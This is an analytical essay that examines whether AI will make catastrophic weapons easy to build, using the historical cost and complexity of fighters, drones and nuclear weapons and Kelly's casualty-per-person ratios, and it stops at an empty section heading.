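# Weapons complexity, infrastructure and whether AI will make catastrophic weapons easy to build

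## The argument and its premises

Catastrophic weapons are those that can kill thousands of people or more in one use. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, and some chemical and biological weapons also qualify. States have built nearly all of them so far. Since about 2023, when chatbots began to answer detailed scientific questions, researchers, AI companies and governments have disagreed about whether AI will let small groups or individuals build such weapons.

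One camp expects AI to make the means of mass killing easy to obtain. The best-known statement of this view comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the same person rarely has both. People with the ability tend to have long training, a career and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that AI will change this by giving people with the motive an expert's ability.

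The other camp replies that weapons have historically become harder to build, and that the instructions were never the hard part. Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium, goes further, proposing that one person's power to kill has not increased over time. Most versions of the reply are more modest.

### The five steps

Set out in full, the reply runs as follows.

1. Weapons have become more complex, more costly and more dependent on infrastructure. Complexity here means the number of parts, skills and interactions that must work together for a weapon to function. Infrastructure means the plants, suppliers, power, test sites and institutions that a small group cannot build for itself.
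2. Catastrophic weapons share this pattern.
3. The main barriers to building them are materials, skill and organisation rather than information.
4. AI mainly supplies information and design.
5. So AI will not make catastrophic weapons easy to build.

This argument combines claims from different people. The scholarly version of step 1 comes from Gilli and Gilli, who argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that military technology has become exponentially more complex. They say this has made the best weapons harder to imitate, and has more than offset the spread of know-how through globalisation and better communications. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China has struggled to match American fighter aircraft. Their thesis is about rivalry between great powers and does not address lone attackers or chatbots.

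Specialists in arms control come closest to making the remaining steps of the argument. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year collecting the judgements of experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through interviews, a survey and a workshop. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the work. They conclude that AI has not changed the core barriers and that its effect so far is evolutionary. They also grant that AI lowers some barriers for less capable actors, so theirs is a hedged version of step 5. Their conclusion rests on expert judgement because, as they note, there are hardly any historical cases of a weapons programme using AI.

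Historians of weapons programmes also object to claims of "de-skilling", the idea that a new technology lets less trained people do what once required experts. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, analysts have made this claim about one biological technique after another since the 1980s, each time looking at access to technology and overlooking practical skill. Sceptics of AI regulation made a similar case in early 2024, when Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *AI Biorisk* combined steps 3 and 4 to argue that governments should control specialised equipment and leave AI models alone. The public-health writer Katelyn Jetelina is more cautious in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), writing that AI helps people acquire knowledge faster but that physical laboratory work will remain necessary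 for the foreseeable future. Jetelina accepts step 4 but treats step 3 as an open question, since nobody has established how much of the barrier is knowledge.

The critics include heads of AI companies, such as Amodei, and working biologists. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with colleagues from SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, challenge step 3 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. The experts who survey the evidence for governments fall between the two camps. In their October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), they report "significant debate" about whether the AI systems of the time would substantially help realistic attackers.

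### Kinds of barrier

A barrier is anything that stops a willing actor from obtaining a working weapon. Suppose an aircraft maker published every drawing of one of its airliners, and a rich enthusiast downloaded them. The enthusiast would have most of the knowledge needed to build the airliner but would still face many barriers. Materials are one, since few suppliers make the alloys and composites. Equipment is another, since some of the presses, ovens and test rigs are the size of a house. Skill is also a barrier, because the drawings show how tight a joint must be but don't give anyone the skill to make it. So is organisation, because hundreds of firms have to deliver parts that fit together, in the right order. Finally, nobody can assemble an airliner unnoticed, so the risk of detection is a barrier for anyone who needs to keep the work secret.

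The Gillis draw the same lesson about stolen secrets. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), they say modern weapons are so hard to imitate that industrial espionage and reverse engineering bring far less advantage than they once did. If a state with spies, engineers and factories cannot use another state's plans to build an equally good aircraft, plans alone must be worth rather little.

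Much of the dispute about AI concerns the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on as text, figures or formulas. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Hyperdimensional illustrates the gap with hare à la royale, an elaborate French dish that a reader still cannot cook after getting the recipe from ChatGPT.

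Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the idea further. Some tacit knowledge lies in the habits of a single person, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work, so no individual holds all of it. On this view, a chatbot's step-by-step guidance only adds explicit knowledge, however detailed it is, and a user without a background in the field cannot tell correct advice from mistaken advice.

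Jia and colleagues think that the term covers too much. It groups manual skills that people pick up fairly quickly with expert judgement that takes years, which makes several obstacles of very different difficulty look like one large one. They argue that what matters for security is which kinds of know-how a person actually needs to cause a dangerous outcome, and that some expert judgement may not be among them. Their colleague Jasper Götting offers a different objection in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a piece of journalism from early 2026. He suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold all the scattered pieces in mind without years of experience, whereas an AI system can. If Götting is right, part of what looked like skill was information all along, and steps 3 and 4 separate the two in the wrong place. Neither objection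 applies to the knowledge held by teams and organisations, though how much that matters depends on whether the project needs a team.

A design, too, is not yet a working weapon. Bajema and Zarka list several gaps between the two. For example, a simulation can succeed where the experiment fails, and someone who can design a thing may be unable to produce it reliably or at scale. AI is most capable at the digital steps, such as design and simulation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also insists that a biological agent, meaning a microbe or toxin, is not yet a weapon, whoever or whatever designed it.

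The distinction between a state-of-the-art weapon and a sufficient one causes the argument the most trouble. A state-of-the-art weapon is the best-performing weapon of its time, such as a new fighter aircraft. A sufficient weapon is any weapon good enough to cause the harm in question, however crude. In the aircraft example, someone who only wants to fly doesn't need the airliner drawings. Amateurs build light aircraft from plans in their garages, and they can still do so even though airliners have become more complex. Similarly, showing that fighters have become harder to copy does not show that a crude means of mass killing has.

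### What would count against each step

Step 1 would be weaker if latecomers could copy advanced weapons quickly and cheaply. Whether they can is disputed, and *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate over the Gillis' thesis in the journal that had published it. The argument would suffer more if the best weapons had become more expensive while a given amount of destruction had become cheaper, because step 1 would then be true but would not support the conclusion.

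Strong evidence against step 2 would be a catastrophic weapon that a small group built without an industrial base, or a steady fall in the staff, money and time that one kind of weapon requires. The computer scientist Bill Joy predicted in 2000, in a passage that Amodei quotes at length, that the dangerous technologies of the new century would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. The step may also hold for one class of weapon and fail for another, which makes any single conclusion about "catastrophic weapons" suspect. Bajema and Zarka themselves contrast nuclear weapons, which depend on rare material, very large facilities and tightly regulated supply chains, with biological weapons, which share their underlying science with a fast-growing commercial industry.

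Step 3 is a claim about why people have failed, or have never tried. It would look weak if well-funded groups with willing staff had failed chiefly for lack of information that an adviser could have given them, and stronger if they had had the information and failed anyway. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether knowledge is what holds people back. The same article mentions that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that knowledge is not the only thing missing, but the other missing thing may be the wish to kill, which step 3 does not mention. The people Amodei has in mind already have that motive, so its absence among biologists is little reassurance about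 them.

Step 4 can be tested by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. If novices, people without training or laboratory experience in the relevant field, did much better at hands-on work with AI than with the internet alone, AI would be supplying more than information. The word *mainly* in step 4 is already somewhat doubtful, because general-purpose AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

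Bajema and Zarka also say they would change their minds if robots could do the manual work, or if AI systems matched human knowledge in every field and began to advance science by themselves. Their case rests partly on the observation that public models often give plausible but false answers that only an expert would catch. That observation is about the models of 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

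Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, step 5 could be false, because the barriers affect one another. A builder with better advice wastes less material, needs fewer specialists and pursues fewer dead ends, so information can substitute for some of the other scarce resources. How far it can do so is an empirical question that the word "information" in step 3 does not settle.

### Three different conclusions

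People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that building a catastrophic weapon will not be easy for a lone actor, a person who plans and acts without an organisation. Others go further and conclude that AI will not make it easier for anyone, or that there is little cause for concern. Each of these conclusions needs its own support.

AI can make a difficult project easier without making it easy. Suppose a project has four independent hurdles and a one-in-ten chance of clearing each. The chance of clearing them all is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance at one hurdle to nine in ten and the others stay the same, the total becomes 9 in 10,000. Success is nine times as likely, but the project is still very hard. Help with one hurdle achieves nothing only if another is impossible to clear, for example because the project needs an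 engine that nobody will sell and the builder cannot make. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". That is a claim that the task has become easier, and it can be true even if sceptics are right that the task remains hard.

"Not easier for anyone" is also the conclusion that the sceptics' own evidence supports least. AI could help sophisticated actors even if a lone actor still couldn't build a weapon. Bajema and Zarka distinguish uplift for the unskilled from "raising the ceiling", or helping actors who are already skilled, and the experts they interviewed expected capable states to gain the most. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Richard Moulange, a British biosecurity policy researcher, told 80,000 Hours that people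 should worry about AI helping even a state like Russia to build something worse than the world has yet seen.

Whether there is cause for concern depends on things the five steps leave out, including how many people want to kill on this scale and how many deaths a single success would cause. The sceptics have a good point about motive. Bajema and Zarka observe that capability and intent have rarely coincided, and that violent groups usually find conventional weapons easier to get and control. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own case is a version of this, that most disturbed people may lack the patience for a project lasting months. He answers that even a rare motive has to arise only once, and that casualties could run into the millions. When the stakes are that high, even a small probability can justify a good deal of effort, and calling the weapons "not easy" to build doesn't establish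 how small the probability is.

The leading sceptics also recommend precautions. Hyperdimensional called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and checks on the customers of automated laboratories. Bajema and Zarka want regular tests of new AI models for uplift, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They disagree with Amodei largely about where governments should place the obstacles. He wants safeguards on the models as well, and sees DNA screening as a complement to them rather than a replacement.

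## Have weapons become more complex and costly?

Fighter aircraft are the best case for testing the first step of the argument, because governments have published fighter prices for decades and analysts have studied them since the 1970s.

### Augustine's law

Norman Augustine, who worked in the Pentagon and as an aerospace executive, collected the prices of American tactical aircraft, starting with a Wright brothers' machine of 1910, and found that they had grown exponentially. He published the trend in 1979 and jokingly extended it to 2054, when the whole defence budget would buy a single aircraft.

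"Augustine's law" has two wordings. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives it as a rise of roughly tenfold every 20 years, which is about 12% a year, compounded. Eskew's *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length* quotes Augustine giving a factor of four every 10 years, or about 15% a year.

These are different trends, since fourfold growth every 10 years is sixteenfold in 20, not tenfold. The most likely reason is rounding, because Augustine was describing a line through scattered points and "an order of magnitude" is a loose phrase. But the difference compounds. Over the 70 years from 1910 to 1980, the slower rate multiplies the price by about 3,200 and the faster one by about 16,000.

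Both rates are in nominal dollars, so part of each is ordinary inflation. Eskew, then at the Center for Naval Analyses, adjusted the prices of 17 fighter and attack aircraft for inflation. He compared the hundredth aircraft of each type, because early copies cost more while workers are still learning to build them. He then allowed for weight, speed and the number built each year. In *Augustine's Law*, Johnstone (2022) repeated the analysis with 23 aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters.

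| Unit cost of US fighters | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Augustine's "tenfold every 20 years", nominal | from 1910 | 12% |
| Augustine's "fourfold every 10 years", nominal | from 1910 | 15% |
| Eskew, after inflation | 1950–1980 | 5% |
| Eskew, after inflation, weight, speed and production rate | 1950–1980 | 3.3% |
| Johnstone, after inflation | 1949–2019 | 6.6% |
| Johnstone, after inflation, per pound of aircraft | 1949–2019 | 4.4% |
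| Johnstone, nominal | since 1980 | 4% |

American consumer prices rose by about 3% a year between 1913 and 2019, so inflation alone does not explain the drop from 15% to 5%. Eskew also studied a later and narrower set of aircraft than Augustine did, which suggests that prices grew fastest in the decades when biplanes gave way to jets.

The last row of the table does not fit Augustine's law. Johnstone calculates that Augustine's trend implied a fighter costing $6.24 billion by 2019, but the actual cost was about $146 million. Even the slower version of the law implied more than $2 billion. Growth of 4% a year is still one and a half times the inflation rate, but it amounts to a real rise of only one or two per cent a year.

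CSIS, by contrast, describes continued rapid growth and quotes Augustine's 2010 verdict that the trend was "right on target", but its prices don't support this very well. It puts the average F-35 at $140 million when the aircraft became operational in 2016, while the F-22, which entered service 11 years earlier, cost around $143 million in the estimate that Gilli and Gilli use. Prices may start rising quickly again, as the Air Force secretary expected the next crewed fighter to cost about $300 million. The safest summary is that fighters have become much more expensive in real terms since the 1940s, and that most of the rise came before 1980.

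### Why the price rose

Weapons prices can rise because the weapons become harder to make or because labour and metal become more expensive. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) distinguishes economic factors, such as wages and the price of materials and equipment, from the performance that the armed services demanded. It found that costs rose faster than common measures of inflation for every type of military aircraft, including trainers and cargo planes.

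The economy accounted for a modest part of the price increase. According to a press account by Sandra Erwin, labour costs had grown only slightly faster than inflation over the previous quarter century, and labour had become a smaller share of the price as manufacturers bought in more of their parts. The prices of most materials and equipment had kept pace with inflation, except for specialty metals and avionics (an aircraft's electronics). Among the causes that came from buyers, RAND names the demand for stealth and lower weight. It also names regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health. These are hard to classify as either economic causes or buyers' demands because the government is both the customer and the lawmaker.

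Smaller orders are another popular explanation. Erwin reports that RAND rejected them as the main cause, but they probably contributed. In Eskew's model, doubling the yearly production rate cuts the unit cost by roughly a quarter. By Johnstone's figures, American factories were building a first-generation jet at a rate of about 510 a year when they reached the hundredth aircraft, and a fifth-generation jet at only 33 a year. If Eskew's relationship held over that range, the slowdown would have roughly tripled the unit cost. But Johnstone estimates that the cost of a fighter of fixed weight rose more than ninefold, from $12 million to $113 million in 2018 dollars. He also suspects that high prices caused the small orders rather than the reverse.

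The extra spending mostly went on better performance. Augustine had believed that cost was more closely related to time than to any technical measure. Johnstone tested this against a performance score that analysts had calculated for aircraft up to the fourth generation, which combined payload, range, speed, manoeuvrability and several other qualities. The score accounted for about 85% of the variation in cost. This supports the first step of the argument, that states paid more because they wanted machines that did more. It also means that the rise in cost reflects a choice, which matters for the later question of what a less demanding buyer would have to pay.

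### Complexity and imitation

Gilli and Gilli offer more direct signs of complexity than price. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

Extra parts cause trouble because they have to work together. A system with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, so these numbers exaggerate the difficulty, but the work of checking for conflicts can still grow much faster than the number of parts. Lines of code are a cruder measure of complexity, because some of the growth in software replaced mechanical systems and a long program can be simpler than a short one. Even so, the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, could not taxi in a straight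 line without constant corrections from software that drew on more than 20 years of earlier work.

The Gillis argue that complexity obstructs imitators in two ways. The first concerns what they call absorptive capacity, the laboratories, test sites, factories and trained people that a country needs before it can use someone else's design. In the First World War, car makers could build aircraft and tanks with their existing plant. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Today weapons require such specialised tools and skills that civilian industry is of limited help. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them.

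The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, much of which is now spread across whole organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector or a kidnapped designer could supply only a fraction of what an imitator needs. The knowledge also decays. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and when the Air Force looked into resuming production in 2017, the estimated cost was $10 billion, even though the Americans had all the blueprints.

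To test the theory, the Gillis compared two rising powers. Britain's *Dreadnought*, commissioned in 1906, made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade's experience of building warships and had neglected the relevant research, yet it matched the design within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British and German fleets fired with almost equal accuracy.

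China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more help. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon's servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, and it spent around $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with weak engines and with features that made it easier to detect than the F-22. Nor was it especially cheap. The Gillis cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each aircraft, which is 16% to 30% less than an F-22. (They put the saving at 14% to 20%, which does not match the prices they quote.)

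Two cases are weak evidence for a theory about 150 years of technology, and they differ in more than complexity. Imperial Germany lacked experience with battleships, but its steel and chemical firms were among the best in the world, and its armour plate was better than Britain's. China in the 1990s could build only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from how far behind each country started.

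Other critics questioned how much China's shortcomings mattered. Professor Robert Farley pointed out that China was still ahead of every country except the United States. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answered that second place can be worth little when a few loose fasteners are enough to make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. They added that a Soviet physicist had published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and that stealth had barely spread since. Before he joined the debate in Horowitz and colleagues, Michael Horowitz had taken nearly the opposite view. In work that the Gillis quote, he warned that closer ties between military and commercial technology could make military technology increasingly "lootable".

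### The Chinese case in 2026

The Gillis' account of the J-20 is out of date. In 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed at the Zhuhai air show had Russian engines, which the Gillis read as a sign that China did not trust its own. Li (2026) reports in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* that a version with Chinese engines appeared at the same show in 2021. Li's newspaper, the Chinese state-owned Global Times, quotes a commentator who credits those engines with sustained supersonic flight, which the early J-20 lacked.

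Independent reporting also points to rapid progress. The J-20A, an upgraded model of the J-20 stealth fighter, flew in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) describes the J-20 fleet as growing at an impressive pace. China is also testing a newer and heavier stealth aircraft, the J-36, and *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026) follows changes in its design. The key remaining questions about the J-20A, according to the Croatian newspaper report *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (Jutarnji list, 2026), are the switch to the WS-15, a more powerful Chinese engine, and how fast the aircraft reaches combat units. Air shows reveal little about stealth or software.

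The gap has narrowed, which is consistent with the 2019 article. The Gillis wrote that China was not destined to fail, only that it could not catch up at a fraction of the usual cost and time. The J-20 supports that claim. More than 20 years passed between the start of the programme and the public debut of a J-20 with Chinese engines, despite the stolen designs and the backing of the world's second-largest economy.

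### Procurement as a rival explanation

CSIS doubts that complexity makes fighters expensive. It cites a 2009 study by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no growth in cost. If complex commercial products can improve without costing much more, the problem may be how governments buy weapons. CSIS blames mergers among defence contractors, contracts that repay a firm's costs and add a fee, and how the Pentagon sets requirements.

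The rocket company SpaceX is its main example. NASA entered the Falcon 9 rocket's performance into a standard cost model, which predicted that development would cost nearly $4 billion under the agency's usual management and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $400 million, including the cost of an earlier rocket.

This is good evidence that procurement wastes money, but waste cannot be the whole explanation. *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production*, a 1980s article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the growth in American fighter costs at around 7% a year after adjusting for inflation and smaller orders. It reported the same rate for other NATO countries' fighters and, as far as anyone could estimate, a similar trend for Soviet ones, even though the Soviet Union had no private contractors and no Congress seeking local jobs. Johnstone also found that the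 price of airliners per pound rose by 2.0% to 2.4% a year after inflation, about half the rate for fighters, even though airlines buy in a commercial market.

The comparison with cars is in dispute. Augustine, quoted by Johnstone, wrote that ships and tanks doubled in cost every decade, about 7% a year in nominal dollars, and that the cost of cars and houses grew at close to this rate. The disagreement may be due to method, since adjusting car prices for improvements such as better brakes and engines shows much less growth than comparing showroom prices.

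Computer chips are a problem for step 1 of the argument, which doesn't distinguish complexity and dependence on infrastructure from cost. Chips have become more complex and more dependent on infrastructure while becoming cheaper to buy. A modern processor has billions of transistors and can be very cheap, but only a few firms have the plants to make the most advanced ones. Price alone therefore doesn't show whether a small group could make something or whether it is inherently difficult to make.

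### Which weapons the data leave out

The cost series includes only the aircraft that a rich state chose to buy at each date, which were usually close to the best available, so it does not measure how the cost of building to the old standard changed. Augustine thought that new technology did not have to cost more than old technology. He argued that costs rose because new technology made new capabilities possible, which designers then "crammed into each new generation of a product".

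In Johnstone's figures, the cost of a fighter of fixed weight rose about fourfold between the first and fourth generations, from $12 million to $51 million, while the average performance score rose about fivefold. The comparison is rough because fighters also became heavier, but there is little sign here that a given amount of performance became more expensive. The price of the best aircraft can therefore rise for decades while the price of an adequate one stays flat or falls.

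Older designs, like the light aircraft that amateurs build, may become easier to make. The Gillis mention that self-taught people assembled aircraft engines in their repair shops in the 1900s and 1910s. Both the knowledge and the tools are better today. In The Diplomat, the Gillis accept that technologies spread as they mature, and present stealth as a remarkably slow case.

Fighters keep getting more complex because they have to survive against an opponent who is improving too. Better radar made stealth necessary, and better sensors now demand still more precise manufacturing. The Gillis call this a competition between hiders and seekers, in which a minor flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent machine. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of unprotected people doesn't face an improving defence, so the escalation that explains the F-35 need not apply to a sufficient weapon. Such a weapon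 may still be very hard to build, but for different reasons.

### Cheap drones

Drones are the clearest exception to the trend toward more complex and costly weapons. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought each other with enormous numbers of small drones, many assembled largely from commercial parts. These drones regularly destroy far more expensive vehicles.

The Gillis did not predict this. In 2019 they told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". They gave three reasons for scepticism: simple countermeasures could defeat the drones of the time, reliable drones were hard to develop, and most countries lacked the communications networks to use them. Countermeasures do stop many drones in Ukraine, but the Gillis underestimated how much less this matters when an army can afford to lose most of the drones it launches.

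They had already conceded part of the point in the same interview, when Gady compared the price of a long-range anti-ship missile, at most a little over $1 million, with that of an American aircraft carrier, more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called this "a valid objection" and agreed that the means of attacking a platform often cost much less than the platform. But he replied that China would not be building its own carriers and submarines if missiles were enough. That is a fair answer about great powers, which want to control seas and skies as well as deny them to others, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who only wants to destroy.

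The Gillis expected the cost of advanced drones to move towards that of crewed aircraft, and their prediction has held up better at the expensive end of the market. The US Air Force wants autonomous drones that can fly alongside its fighters. CSIS reports that an early programme aimed for $3 million apiece, but the estimate for its successor was $25 million to $30 million. That is roughly a tenfold rise in eight years, faster than the rate in Augustine's law. The new drones would still cost about a tenth as much as the planned crewed fighter. The price of a drone therefore depends on the performance an army asks for, and armies that settle for less can still buy in bulk.

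Cheap drones also show that a weapon can depend on large-scale infrastructure and still be within reach of small groups. No small group could build the factories that make a drone's motors, batteries, cameras and chips, but anyone can buy these parts on the consumer market. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a blurring of the line between civilian and military technology in how firms develop and produce them, and warns that goods once classed as civilian may need controls as a result. Dependence on infrastructure keeps a weapon out of reach only when outsiders cannot buy what the infrastructure produces, either because governments restrict sales or because the product has no civilian use.

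A small drone is not a catastrophic weapon, so its price is not direct evidence of what it costs to kill thousands of people at once, though it does show that step 2 does not follow from step 1. States that want the best conventional weapons need larger organisations and more accumulated experience than they did a century ago, but that does not set a minimum size for a group that wants a cruder weapon. The relevant evidence for catastrophic weapons is what it has taken over time to kill a given number of people, and what the programmes that tried to build such weapons needed.

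## How much harm one person can do

Destruction can become cheaper even as weapons become harder to build. America's hydrogen bombs are far more intricate than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and few countries could make one, yet a given amount of explosive energy now costs a tiny fraction of what it did in 1945. How much harm a small group or a single person can do therefore also depends on who pays for the complexity and how many people it takes to use the finished weapon.

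### The price of a kilotonne

The yield of a nuclear weapon is its explosive energy, measured in kilotonnes (thousands of tonnes) of TNT. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the cost of one American hydrogen bomb, the B83, at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, which he calls "astonishingly low". He estimates that a kilotonne of energy would cost around $50,000 as electricity.

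The first atomic bombs were far more expensive. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, cost $2 billion at the time, or around $30 billion in 2012 dollars (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). The two bombs dropped on Japan had a combined yield of roughly 36 kilotonnes, so each kilotonne cost more than $800 million. On these figures, the price per kilotonne has fallen by a factor of about 100,000. The price per unit of area destroyed has fallen somewhat less, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. A bomb with 80 times the yield flattens perhaps 19 times the area.

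Nielsen's estimate of the cost per kilotonne is at the low end of what the data allow. His source, Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost*, lists American nuclear bombs at about $4.9 million each in 1996 dollars. Real prices are classified, so this is a rough average for several types of bomb, and Nielsen divided it by the maximum yield of the largest type, 1,200 kilotonnes. Brookings uses the same average for the 300-kilotonne warheads on the MX missile. For one of those warheads, the same calculation gives about $32,000 per kilotonne.

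The bomb also needs an aircraft to deliver it. Bombs and bomber together cost about $11,000 per kilotonne for a B-52 carrying 20 B83s, and about $270,000 per kilotonne for a B-2 stealth bomber carrying 16. Brookings leaves out operations, training, construction and personnel, so the full cost is higher.

More importantly, only a buyer of thousands of bombs gets this price. Suppose a programme costs $30 billion to set up and $5 million for each bomb after that. Ten thousand bombs then cost an average of $8 million each, but the first one costs about $30 billion. The United States has already paid the setup cost, which a newcomer would still have to pay. A low price per kilotonne gives an established nuclear power more destruction for its money, but we can infer very little from it about what a small group could afford, unless the group can get hold of a finished weapon.

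### Kelly's ratios

Kevin Kelly argues on The Technium that one person's power to kill has not increased in 2,000 years. When he asked weapons experts how many people one attacker could kill, they said several hundred, with either old or new technology. He reasons that killing on a large scale is complex and so takes cooperation, and that cooperation breeds resistance because every extra recruit or backer may refuse.

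Kelly suspects that something similar holds for teams, if one divides the deaths by the number of people involved. Nineteen hijackers killed about 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. He puts that at 150 deaths per person at most, and far fewer if al-Qaeda's leaders and helpers are counted. For the atomic bombs, he divides 100,000 to 400,000 deaths by a workforce of 130,000 and gets roughly one death per person, and certainly no more than ten.

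The first ratio is nearly right, since the official count of 2,977 victims gives 157 per hijacker. The second needs more correction. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, reports two clusters of estimates. In the 1940s the US military estimated about 110,000 deaths, and in the 1970s a group of Japanese and international scientists estimated about 210,000. Kelly's workforce figure is the number employed at the project's peak in 1944, but turnover was so high that Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 people had worked on the bombs by August 1945. That lowers the ratio to between 0.2 and 0.4 deaths per worker, which supports Kelly's argument more strongly than his own figure does.

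But Kelly counts everyone who built the atomic bombs, while for September 11 he counts only those who used the airliners as weapons. If he also counted the thousands of people who built the airliners, the ratio for September 11 would drop below one too. Counting only the users in both cases would make the ratio for the atomic bombs much higher. According to the checked crew lists in the Nuclear Museum's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Missions* (2016), 12 men flew on the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima and 13 on the one that bombed Nagasaki.

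| Event | People counted | Number | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Hijackers | 19 | 157 |
| Both atomic bombs | Project staff at the peak | 125,000 | 0.9–1.7 |
| Both atomic bombs | All project staff to August 1945 | 485,000 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Hiroshima | Crews of all seven aircraft on the mission | 70 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Hiroshima | Crew of the bomber | 12 | 5,800–11,700 |
| Nagasaki | Crew of the bomber | 13 | 3,100–5,400 |

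Kelly also writes that more powerful technology needs more people to operate it. The war against Japan is a counterexample. In March 1945 the United States sent about 280 bombers, with some 3,000 airmen, on a raid that killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo, or roughly 30 per airman. Five months later a single bomber carrying an atomic bomb did damage on a similar scale. The atomic bomb took far more labour than the Tokyo raid, but nearly all of that labour was in the factories, and very few people were needed to drop the bomb.

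The weapon determines which of these numbers matters for a lone actor. States guard their nuclear weapons closely, so an outsider who wants one has to do something like what the builders did. The September 11 hijackers did not need to build a weapon, because they took over airliners that other people had built for another purpose. Kelly acknowledges this possibility but replies that societies work to remove it, for instance by keeping things that can explode away from homes. That is generally true, but the types of airliner the hijackers used had been in service for almost 20 years before anyone acted to prevent this use.

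### Does cooperation breed resistance?

The Manhattan Project fits Kelly's second reason poorly, because half a million people cooperated on the deadliest weapon in history and hardly any of them resisted. Most did not know what they were making. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* describes how Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret.

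On the construction site at Hanford, in Washington State, average worker turnover was 20% a month, and three people resigned for every one who was fired. According to project records reproduced by Wellerstein, illness accounted for 26% of resignations, moving elsewhere for 19%, another job for 14% and poor working conditions for 13%. Moral objections to the bomb aren't on the list, which is unsurprising because the workers had never heard of it.

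A private group can't rely on wartime patriotism or military secrecy, and any member can go to the police. If each member independently had a 1% chance of giving the plot away, a group of ten would have a 90% chance of keeping its secret, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance, and a group of 1,000 would have almost none. Real conspirators aren't independent of one another, and a careful leader can keep most of them ignorant of the plan, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did, but size is still a serious handicap for an illegal project.

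Data on terrorism fit both of Kelly's reasons fairly well. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010 and found that those by organisations tended to be far more lethal than the rest, which suggests that cooperation helps people kill. The United States was an exception, as lone attackers there were generally deadlier. Phillips attributes this to strong American counterterrorism, a form of the resistance Kelly describes, which makes organised attacks harder to carry out. *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe* (Turner, Chermak and Freilich, 2021) also found lone attackers in the United States to be more dangerous, particularly when injuries were counted as well as deaths.

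### The record of lone attackers

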